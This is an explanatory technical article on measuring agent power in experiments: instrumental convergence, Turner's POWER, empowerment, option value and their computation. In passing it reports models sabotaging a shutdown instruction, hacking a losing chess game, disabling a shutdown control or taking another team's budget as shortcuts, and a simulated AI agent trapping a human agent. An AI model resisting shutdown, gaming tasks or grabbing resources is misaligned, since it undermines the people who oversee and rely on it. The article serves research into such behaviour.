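# Measuring power and option value in agent experiments: empowerment, reachable states, attainable utility and resource tallies

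## What does it mean to measure an agent's power?

In research on artificial agents, an agent's power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Much of the interest in it comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom put forward. According to this thesis, some means, such as staying in operation, holding resources or keeping options open, help with nearly any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. Instrumental behavior serves an agent's goal indirectly, by securing such means.

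To find out whether a particular agent behaves this way, an experimenter has to measure how much the agent can do from its current position and determine whether it acted to get there. Experiments often use a substitute for this measurement. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on research into AI "scheming", gives two examples: a model that hacks a chess game it is losing, and a model that sabotages an instruction to shut itself down. Either event may be alarming, but neither shows how much the agent can do. An agent that blocks its own shutdown might be able to move freely around a building, or it might be unable to leave one room.

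### A small world with a key

A planning agent starts at the bottom of a hallway on a five-by-five grid. Its task is to reach an unobstructed exit a few steps away. At the top of the hallway is a key to some side rooms, one of which holds a ladder and a crowbar. The agent walks up the hallway and takes the key before going to the exit. Did it gather more control than the task needed?

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) built most of this world in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Their agent could pick up or put down a key at the top of a hallway, and enter the side regions only while it held the key. It had no exit to reach and no task. They rewarded it for standing where its choices could most affect its future, and it went to the key, took it, and settled on the middle square.

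An experimenter can describe such a world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that matters, which here is the agent's square and whether it holds the key. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the rewards from that state on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent considers or the measure covers. A discount factor implies a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is two steps at γ = 0.5 and a hundred at γ = 0.99, the discount factor Ji and colleagues used for the key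 world.

Many agents see camera images instead of such a list of states. A neural network compresses each image into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and the space of these vectors is called the latent space. A world model is a learned model that predicts how states, or here latent vectors, change in response to actions. A planning agent can use it to try out actions before it moves. The key, which was a yes-or-no entry in the listed state, is now a small difference across hundreds of numbers, if the network keeps that information at all.

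### Having power, using it and seeking it

When the agent is standing in the hallway with the key, we can ask how much power it has in that state, how much of that power it goes on to use, and whether it fetched the key to gain that power. A single score can easily conflate these three questions.

Having power depends on an agent's position. Ji and colleagues give the example of a hiker on a peak with several trails down. At the top, the hiker is "being in control", and after picking a trail and descending, the hiker is "actively exerting control". They measure the first as potential empowerment, which is the most information an agent's actions or skills could carry about its future state. They measure the second as effective empowerment, which is the information that the skills of one particular policy do carry. An agent that stands in the middle of the grid with the key, and does the same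 thing there whichever skill it is meant to use, has high potential empowerment but no effective empowerment.

An agent's power depends on what it knows as well as on the state it is in. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Their main definition assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. In an appendix, they replace that policy with the best one the agent knows about. For an agent that has never learned what keys do, the two definitions can lead to quite different measures of its power in the hallway.

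An agent tends to lose power by using it. In *Summary of the sequence*, a set of gridworld experiments on formal power, Harris describes a single-minded maximizer that first accumulates power and then uses it up, closing off options as it nears its objective until none are left. He proposes plotting power at each state along a run to see whether it rises and then falls. The whole curve matters because measuring power only at the end can hide differences between agents. In the small world, if reaching the exit ends the episode, every successful agent finishes with no options, whether it went straight there or emptied the side rooms first.

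Seeking power is harder to define. Turner and colleagues do so by comparing actions. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. This definition depends on where actions lead, so it would apply equally to an agent that wanted the side rooms and to one whose only path to the exit happened to cross the key's square.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a behavioral test for an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car was a side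 effect, because he would still light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed. The test also covers intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stay switched on, because it would skip either step if somebody guaranteed the result.

Applied to the key, the test is to open the side rooms for good and see what the agent does. If it now walks straight to the exit, it had been fetching the key for access. If it still goes up the hallway, it wanted something else. (A fair version of this comparison needs control worlds and a stated baseline.)

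Published experiments suggest that seeing an agent pick up a key reveals little about why it did so. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid set out as text. When a locked door blocked the path to the goal, the model took the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still took the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. A key that opens nothing adds no power, so these pickups look more like a learned association than an attempt to gain control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a gridworld robot that had no task reward and was trained to increase the power of a human who shared the grid. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock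 a door and then step out of the way. Together with the agent of Ji and colleagues, these experiments give at least four explanations for taking a key: the task required it, it was a distraction, it increased someone else's power, or it increased the agent's own.

### Why the task score does not help

Every such experiment already measures the reward earned on the task, but we can't answer any of these questions from it. For example, in DoorKey, a standard test world, the agent must take a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version in which an agent that finishes gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and an agent that fails gets 0.

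With that reward and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the open exit of the small world in 20 steps earns 0.82, whether or not it is carrying the key, provided the key lay on its way. An agent that takes four extra steps earns 0.784, whether it spends them fetching the key or bumping into a wall. For agents that reach the exit, the reward reflects only the number of steps taken. It does not measure what the agent could have done with the key, whether it did any of it, or why it took the key.

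Results from language-model agents support the same conclusion. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran ten models through seven workplace tasks on a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the control that would shut a machine down. They scored completion and shortcut use separately. In the seven conditions that left the official route open, the models completed 98.9% of runs and took the shortcut in 49 of 1,470. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often when it helped with the task than when it did not. The completion score could hardly have shown that difference, because it was already close to 100%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the shortcut score labels a type of action and does not establish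 the model's motive.

### Four kinds of number

Researchers can score power itself in four main ways. Empowerment measures how much information the agent's actions carry about its future. It is higher when the agent holds the key, because different plans then lead to more distinguishable places. A reachable-state count is the number of states the agent can get to within a stated number of steps or with a stated probability. Attainable utility is how well the agent could do at a given goal from its current state, and an experimenter can compute it for several goals, such as reaching the exit, getting the crowbar or standing in the far corner. A resource tally adds up what the agent holds, so the key adds one regardless of what it opens.

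A resource tally is the easiest of these measures to compute and has the weakest link to theory. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to keep options open under certain symmetry conditions on the environment, but they only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this conjecture. Tarsney (2025) partly fills the gap in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats money, energy and compute as power insofar as they raise an agent's chance of success at any goal it might set itself, and he grants that this involves a good deal of idealization. The useless key of Arghal and colleagues does not meet that condition, yet it would still have raised a tally by one in 17% of runs.

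### Three tests for a measure

A measure of power should first of all rank situations correctly. The standard here is POWER, which Turner and colleagues define as the normalized average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best value attainable from a state. Another measure need not reproduce POWER's values, but it should rank a junction in a maze above a dead end if POWER does.

Even this standard depends on an assumed spread of goals. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations can predict which one an agent is more likely to choose if we know almost nothing about its goals. His proof uses a pair of options. With four possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and face equal odds on the other three, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers to rule that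 one out, because it then gets a satisfactory result for certain rather than with probability 5/6. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/2 chance rather than 1/3. Which option confers more power therefore depends on which kind of agent we assume is more common.

An experimenter's choices include the assumed goals and the horizon, and a measure is easier to trust when it requires few such choices and its results don't depend heavily on them. Harris computed POWER on a small maze. For a short-sighted agent, all the junctions scored about the same, while for a far-sighted one, POWER was concentrated in the few cells near the center of the whole maze. The horizon matters even more in the key world of Ji and colleagues, where the agent could pick up the key and put it down again on the same square. Turner and colleagues proved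 that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in a single step that always succeeds, the POWER of those states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, having the key on that square can therefore change POWER by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and at most 0.5 when γ = 0.5.

An agent's measured power also depends on how the state is described. Suppose the grid where the key opens nothing has N open squares. If a state is just the agent's position, the agent can reach N states both before and after it takes the key. If the state also records whether the agent holds the key, it can reach about 2N states before the pickup but only N afterward, because it can't put the key down. Measured by reachable states, the same useless pickup therefore either leaves the agent's power unchanged or reduces it by about half.

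The last test is whether the measure can be computed when the agent works from pixels or learned vectors. Exact computation is already out of reach on a small grid, since five actions on 25 squares allow up to 5²⁵ deterministic policies, about 3 × 10¹⁷. For their plain five-by-five grid, Ji and colleagues instead sampled 500 random reward directions from each starting square, which gave them a lower bound on potential empowerment. They could do this because they knew the dynamics exactly. A latent space has no list of squares to start from, and its dynamics are only estimated. Ji and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had maximized potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings.

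## What is the formal notion of power?

Turner and colleagues quantify the ability to achieve many goals by representing each goal as a reward function R. The value of a state s under the best policy for R, written V*_R(s, γ), measures how well an agent starting in s could achieve that goal. POWER averages this value over many reward functions, with two corrections.

### Building the definition

The average is over a reward distribution, D, an assumed spread of possible goals. A common choice gives every state its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. To estimate the average, we draw many reward functions from D, compute the best value attainable from s under each one, and take the mean. With more draws, the mean approaches E[V*_R(s, γ)], the average optimal value. The best policy can differ between draws because the agent plans only after it knows its goal.

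Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't affect. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that receives a reward of 1/2 at every step has a value of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, though it has the same amount of control in both cases.

Subtracting R(s) fixes the first fault. It leaves γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …, and the weights in this sum add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1, which fixes the second fault:

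POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

POWER is therefore the weighted average reward per step that the agent could get from the next step on, if it acted optimally for whichever goal it turned out to have. Turner and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and can stay wherever it goes.

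### A worked example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small environment. At the start, the agent can shut down permanently, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has two positions past its entrance, and the agent can move between them. In the right room it can also stay in either position, but in the left room it can stay only in the lower one and must step back down from the upper one.

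Suppose rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2. In the right room, the agent settles in whichever position has the larger reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER there is 2/3 at every discount factor.

The lower position on the left takes a little more work. Let its reward be a and the upper position's reward be b. If a is larger, the agent stays put. If b is larger, the agent goes up, has to come back, and keeps alternating. In both cases it gets the larger of a and b on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and it gets a on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The odd steps carry 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight and the even steps carry γ/(1 + γ), which gives

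POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, 0.611 at γ = 0.5, and close to 7/12, or 0.583, when γ is near 1. It falls as γ rises because a short-sighted agent cares only about the next step, on which it can have either reward, while a far-sighted agent also counts all the trips back down.

A longer planning horizon can lower an agent's POWER when the agent can't stay in the state with the highest reward, as in the left room. Harris writes that POWER always increases with the horizon, which is true in his gridworlds because the agent there can stay in any cell.

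### Option value

The right room's POWER is 1/6 higher than shutdown's because the agent picks a position after it learns its goal. If it had to commit to a position beforehand, its average reward would be 1/2 whichever one it chose. Option value is this gain from choosing late, E[max Rᵢ] − max E[Rᵢ], where Rᵢ is the reward for option i.

Take an agent that can reach k end states and stay in any of them, and suppose it is far-sighted enough that the trip there doesn't matter. The chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ. The largest reward therefore averages ∫(1 − xᵏ)dx from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). Committing beforehand yields 1/2, so

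option value = k/(k + 1) − 1/2.

This is 0 for one end state, 1/6 for two, 1/4 for three and 1/3 for five, and it never reaches 1/2. Adding an end state to k existing ones raises it by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so a key that opens a second end state adds 1/6 and a key that opens an eleventh adds 1/132.

When every end state has the same reward distribution, POWER here equals option value plus 1/2, so the two rank situations alike. The rankings can differ when some states are better than others on average. A dead end that always gives a reward of 0.9 has a POWER of 0.9, well above the right room's 2/3, but its option value is zero. An agent that moves there is well placed to achieve the assumed goals but has no choices left.

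Four decades earlier, economists had studied the value of keeping options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. A diner who knows she will want fish gains nothing if the restaurant also serves chicken, but another diner may strictly prefer a menu with both dishes to one with either dish alone. Kreps proved that we can model such a person as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. If she assigns a probability to each possible taste u, she can value a menu A at E[max u(a)], where the maximum is over the items a in A. POWER has the same form, with the agent's possible paths as the menu and reward functions as the tastes.

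Kreps's model does not settle which future tastes the person has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained uniqueness results by enriching the set of things to choose from. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might prefer a menu without dessert. POWER can't represent this preference. The agent always takes the best option for its goal, so an extra option can't lower its POWER if nothing else changes.

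Often something else does change. A reader of Harris's post gave the example of a man buying a used car, where both sides would settle for anything between $5,000 and $10,000. If he publicly and irrevocably commits to paying no more than $5,000, he loses options but gets the car for $5,000. The commitment changes how the seller will respond and so makes a previously unreachable outcome reachable, which we would miss if we counted only the options he gave up.

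### Which goals to average over

POWER depends heavily on the reward distribution D. If D puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. To get general results, Turner and colleagues compare states across all the ways of rearranging the rewards.

For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 1 in both positions of the left room and 0 elsewhere. The lower left position then has a value of 1/(1 − γ) and the right room has a value of 0. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms swaps these values. Turner and colleagues prove that every arrangement that gives the left position more POWER has a partner, produced by such a swap, that gives the right position more, and that no two arrangements share a partner. So at least as many arrangements favor the right position as favor the left. This is what they mean when they write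 that one state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" distributions.

The proof requires an environment symmetric enough that we can relabel states to turn every useful path open to the agent on the left into one open to it on the right. Real environments rarely have this symmetry. For γ = 1, Turner and colleagues prove a version that compares only the patterns an agent can sustain in the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while surviving leaves thousands of these patterns available, so most reward functions favor staying alive.

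An experimenter can avoid part of this difficulty by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Rearranging the rewards then leaves the distribution unchanged, so the "most" result becomes an ordinary inequality between two POWER values. With other distributions, the result compares only two states at a time. Most arrangements might rank shutdown below the left room, and most might rank the left room below the right, but these need not be the same arrangements. The result also counts every arrangement equally, even though designers try to specify good reward functions, which makes some arrangements far more likely than others.

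The Dreamland problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* shows how much the theorems' results depend on counting states. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there over entering either room.

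Suppose Dreamland has 99 states, and the agent can stay in any of them. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 0.99, compared with 2/3 for the right room. If the agent is equally happy counting any of the sheep, all 99 states share one reward and POWER drops to 1/2, the same as for shutdown. The paper presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They can accept that most agents would settle in Dreamland, but then designers could make agents harmless by building a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike, but then counting states is also weak evidence about whether agents avoid shutdown. Measuring POWER with independent rewards assumes that the agent might care about every distinction in the list of states.

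The paper also objects that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have led it to a different state. This is a strong objection to using POWER to predict what a given agent will do, but a weaker one to using it to describe what an agent in that position could do.

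### Agents that don't play perfectly

Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER for the lottery ticket uses a function, pol, that returns the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function.

Their example is a world with an astronomical number of actions. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one end state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon know three of the five end states and almost certainly never find the other two. The table gives POWER at γ = 1 with uniform rewards.

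| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything but the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The ranking of left and right flips when the agent learns the two rare actions. An experimenter who computes POWER from the true dynamics would conclude that an agent going left had given up power, but judged by what the agent knew, it had gained some. The agent can also gain power by learning, without moving.

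The variant is harder to apply because the experimenter has to know what the agent would do for goals it doesn't have. A reader of Harris's post described an extreme case, a superhuman machine so specialized for making paperclips that it would be bad at anything else. Most people would call it powerful. Standard POWER ignores such limits on the agent, so it would give the machine the same score as any other agent in its position. The variant would give it a low score because it would fail at nearly every goal in the average.

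In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the theorems about power-seeking beyond agents that act optimally to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that can be steered toward different outcomes by changing their parameters. He also proves that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking.

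### When more POWER is a detour

An action can lead to more POWER than the alternative and still be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three end states, or northeast, to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the northeastern state 2/3, but going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions.

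Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the best end state is the one only the northern route reaches, the agent should go north. In the other two-thirds of cases, the northern route also leads to the best end state, but with a detour.

The two measures disagree because POWER is an average, while the probability of being optimal ignores how much better the optimal choice is. When going north is the right choice, it raises the agent's long-run reward by 1/4 per step on average. When it is the wrong choice, it only causes a short delay, which hardly matters to a far-sighted agent. An agent should therefore go north if it doesn't yet know its goal, but usually not if it does. A trained agent with a fixed task normally does know its goal, so its failure to move toward higher POWER in an experiment doesn't show that the measure is wrong.

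### Ranking without a number

All these difficulties come from summarizing many goals in one number. Tarsney instead ranks situations without assigning them numbers. His agents care about final outcomes rather than rewards at each step. In any situation, each strategy available to an agent produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A situation gives the agent more power when the set of available lotteries is larger, and Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways.

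He then asks how likely a "random agent" is to choose the more powerful of two situations. A random agent maximizes expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities and practically never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

| Relation | What the more powerful situation offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
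| Inclusion | Every lottery in the other situation, and more | More likely than not to choose it |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the other situation, with room to spare in every direction | Practically certain to choose it |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabeling outcomes | At least as likely as not to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabeling outcomes | More likely than not to choose it |

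Interiority has the strongest effect because, in the stronger situation, the agent can always improve on the lottery it liked best in the weaker situation by shifting some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will therefore accept at least a small risk to get there.

Inclusion covers two familiar cases, survival and free information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealization it could have had that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

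Relabeling outcomes allows more comparisons but weakens the results. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down confers more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1. The second lottery helps only agents that would go down without it, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down.

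This approach leaves many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney concedes that real choices will rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, since almost every action rules something out. The relations become more useful as an agent nears absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because absolute power ranks above nearly everything else.

Inclusion can still serve as a check on numerical measures. If one situation offers every lottery that a second does, the best achievable expected utility is at least as high in the first as in the second for every goal, and so is its average over any distribution of goals. A measure that scores the first situation lower is not measuring the ability to achieve goals.

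### Estimating POWER

Turner and colleagues published code that computes POWER exactly for small environments without randomness. Harris estimated it by sampling reward functions, with an independent uniform reward for each state, then solving each one and averaging the results. Gladstone AI, the company he co-founded, later released the software as an open-source toolkit called POWERplay.

To solve a reward function, he used value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the state's reward plus γ times the highest value among the states the agent could move to next, until the values stop changing. The sampled reward functions play the same role as the auxiliary goals in attainable-utility methods.

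On a three-by-three grid, the center had the most POWER because it is at most two steps from any other cell, while opposite corners are four steps apart. Distance also explains why POWER shifted from the junctions in general to the center when Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99 in his seven-by-seven maze. The agent might need at least 10 steps to reach the best cell from a junction near the edge, but no more than 7 from one near the center. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

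He describes this as instrumental value concentrating in fewer states as the horizon grows, but the concentration is relative. His animation rescales the colors in every frame, so the best cell is always the brightest, however small its lead. Turner and colleagues proved a bound on reversible moves which implies that the POWER of neighboring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The central junction's lead over any other cell is then at most 0.07. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of all 31 open cells approaches 31/32, because a far-sighted agent that can always walk back loses very little by starting in a worse cell.

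An estimate must also be precise enough to detect these small differences. At high γ, each sampled result is close to the largest of 31 uniform rewards, which has a standard deviation of about 0.03. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.001, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.01 but not one much smaller. Using the same sampled reward functions for every cell makes comparisons between cells more precise, because much of the error cancels.

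When two agents share an environment, an agent's POWER depends on what the other does. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents in the same maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They trained the human agent first, froze its policies and then trained the AI agent against them. The two agents' goals were statistically unrelated. At γ = 0.1, the human agent's POWER in one cell was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor next to it, and 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction, where it had more options. When the agents could no longer share a cell, the AI agent in the corridor blocked the way, and the human agent's POWER was 0.640, lower than the 0.651 it had with the AI agent at the junction.

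At γ = 0.99, under the same no-sharing rule, the AI agent had its highest POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, so measuring POWER only at a shorter horizon would have missed it.

Larger experiments are difficult mainly because each sampled goal has to be solved separately. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the remaining error by γ, so reducing it a thousandfold takes 3 sweeps at γ = 0.1 but almost 700 at γ = 0.99. For 31 cells, five actions and 1,000 sampled goals, γ = 0.99 requires over 100 million updates. With two agents, the state has to include both positions, which makes 961 states, and solving for one agent against the other's frozen policies takes about 3.3 billion updates. A third agent would multiply the number of states by 31 again.

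## How well does empowerment track formal power?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions could determine what the agent observes later. Computing it doesn't require specifying goals or solving a planning problem for each goal.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the value of a variable X. If X has k equally likely values, its entropy is log₂k bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a random pick among eight rooms has 3. When the values have unequal probabilities p(x), the entropy H(X) is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

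Mutual information is the average reduction in our uncertainty about one thing when we learn another. If A is an agent's action and S is the state it ends up in, then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the action. Suppose an agent picks one of four doors at random and walks through it. Its final room has an entropy of 2 bits, and learning which door it picked removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Now suppose a gust of wind blows the agent into a random room whatever it does. The final room is just as uncertain as before, but the action tells us nothing about it, and the mutual information is zero.

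An agent that always takes the first door also has zero mutual information, although it could have taken any of the four. Channel capacity doesn't depend on the agent's habits, because it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. For the four doors, it is 2 bits.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. They wanted a general quantity that could replace utility functions, which designers have to adjust case by case. In the usual version, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe in *Empowerment*, the agent settles on a sequence of n actions in advance, carries them out and then reads its sensors. The n-step empowerment of state s is

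Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. The agent never has to behave according to the best distribution, which serves only to score the state.

*Keep Your Options Open* (2008), a later paper by Klyubin and colleagues, describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to the agent. Visibility made a difference in one of their early experiments, retold by Salge and colleagues. Klyubin's group put a box in the middle of a grid and computed five-step empowerment for agents that differed in whether they could push the box and whether they could sense it. Empowerment was higher near the box for an agent that could do both, but it was the same everywhere for an agent that could push the box without sensing it, even though that agent's pushes changed the world just as much. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking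 the way, whether or not the agent could sense it. POWER involves a similar choice, because no reward function can depend on the box if the state description leaves it out.

### Deterministic worlds

In a deterministic world, the action sequence determines the final state, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). H(S) is largest when all reachable final states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by selecting one sequence for each state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. If it can reach k states, its empowerment is therefore log₂k.

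Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a 10-by-10 maze in which the agent could move in four directions or stay put. Its five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits at the worst position, where it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits at the best, where it could reach 46. Squares with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so the five-step calculation reflected some of the global structure that gives a square high POWER at long horizons. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how general this is, and it clearly fails when something important lies beyond the horizon. For example, a movable box does not raise an agent's empowerment if the agent is too far away to reach it in n steps.

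If an agent can go directly to any of k end states and stay there, its POWER is k/(k + 1) with independent uniform rewards, and its empowerment is log₂k. Both rise with k, so they rank such situations the same way, but they rise by different amounts. Going from 2 end states to 4 adds 1 bit of empowerment, as does going from 512 to 1,024. POWER rises by 0.133 in the first case and by about 0.001 in the second.

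### Exact computation with noise

When actions have uncertain results, counting states no longer works, and the best distribution over actions need not be uniform. In a small world adapted from a proof by Ji and colleagues, the agent ends up in room 1 or room 2 and stays there. A safe action always leads to room 2, and a risky one leads to each room with probability 1/2.

The standard method for computing capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action the same probability, which here puts the agent in room 1 with probability 1/4 and in room 2 with probability 3/4. Each action then gets a score for how much its results differ from this average:

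d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂[p(s | a)/p(s)].

This quantity, the action's score, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action's results and the average results. The safe action scores log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the risky action scores 0.208 bits. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats with the new average. In each round, the average score is the current estimate of empowerment.

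| Round | Probability of the risky action | Score, safe | Score, risky | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one update | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The algorithm shifts probability toward the more distinctive action until the scores are equal. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the same steps for continuous states, with an integral in place of the sum.

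With uniform rewards, the POWER of this starting state is 7/12, halfway between 1/2 for an agent with no choice and 2/3 for an agent that can reliably pick either room. Its empowerment is less than a third of the way between the values for the same two agents, 0 and 1 bit. Relative to these ranges, unreliability lowers empowerment more than POWER.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon because the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a separate input. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of 5 steps and almost 9.8 million sequences of 10. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) computed exact five-step empowerment for an agent on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners, eight moves apart. The agent found one food source and stayed near it, partly because the other lay beyond its horizon.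 Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not try a ten-step horizon because they judged it would take too much computation.

Value iteration, which Harris used for POWER, avoids this growth. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that empowerment can't be built up from neighboring states in the same way, so they had to solve every state separately. They had over 90,000 states, because each one combined position, energy and beliefs about the food. In a deterministic world, we can find the reachable states by working outward from the start, without listing every sequence. For harder cases, Salge and colleagues describe an approximation that keeps only the few most informative short sequences and extends those.

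### Potential and effective empowerment

Potential empowerment is a channel capacity, and effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular policy achieves. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to a thesis by Philippe Capdepuy.

One illustration used two policies trained for a robot on a hill that was easier to descend than to climb. The first policy was rewarded for the potential empowerment of the robot's current state, and it climbed to the top. The second had to make the robot's future as informative as possible about a "skill", a label that the robot received at the start and kept. It learned a different route down for each label.

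Suppose four equally good routes lead down, and each of an agent's four skills takes a different one. Ignoring the time spent at the top, effective empowerment is 2 bits. If all four skills instead stay at the top, effective empowerment is zero, but potential empowerment is still 2 bits. Measuring how much power an agent has therefore requires potential empowerment. Effective empowerment gives only a lower bound, which is loose if the agent has learned few skills. Ji and colleagues point out that most large-scale methods for learning skills maximize effective empowerment, often from a single starting state.

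Skill-based definitions of empowerment also change the channel, because a skill is a policy that reacts to what happens, while the original definition fixes the whole action sequence in advance. For example, chance might put the agent in one of two mirror-image rooms. In the first, the left door leads to a garden and the right door to a cellar, and in the second, the doors are swapped. If the agent must commit to "left" or "right" beforehand, either choice gives it an even chance of each destination, so its empowerment is zero, the same as a dead agent's. If it can look around first, it can reliably reach either destination and has 1 bit of empowerment. POWER assumes an agent that can react in this way.

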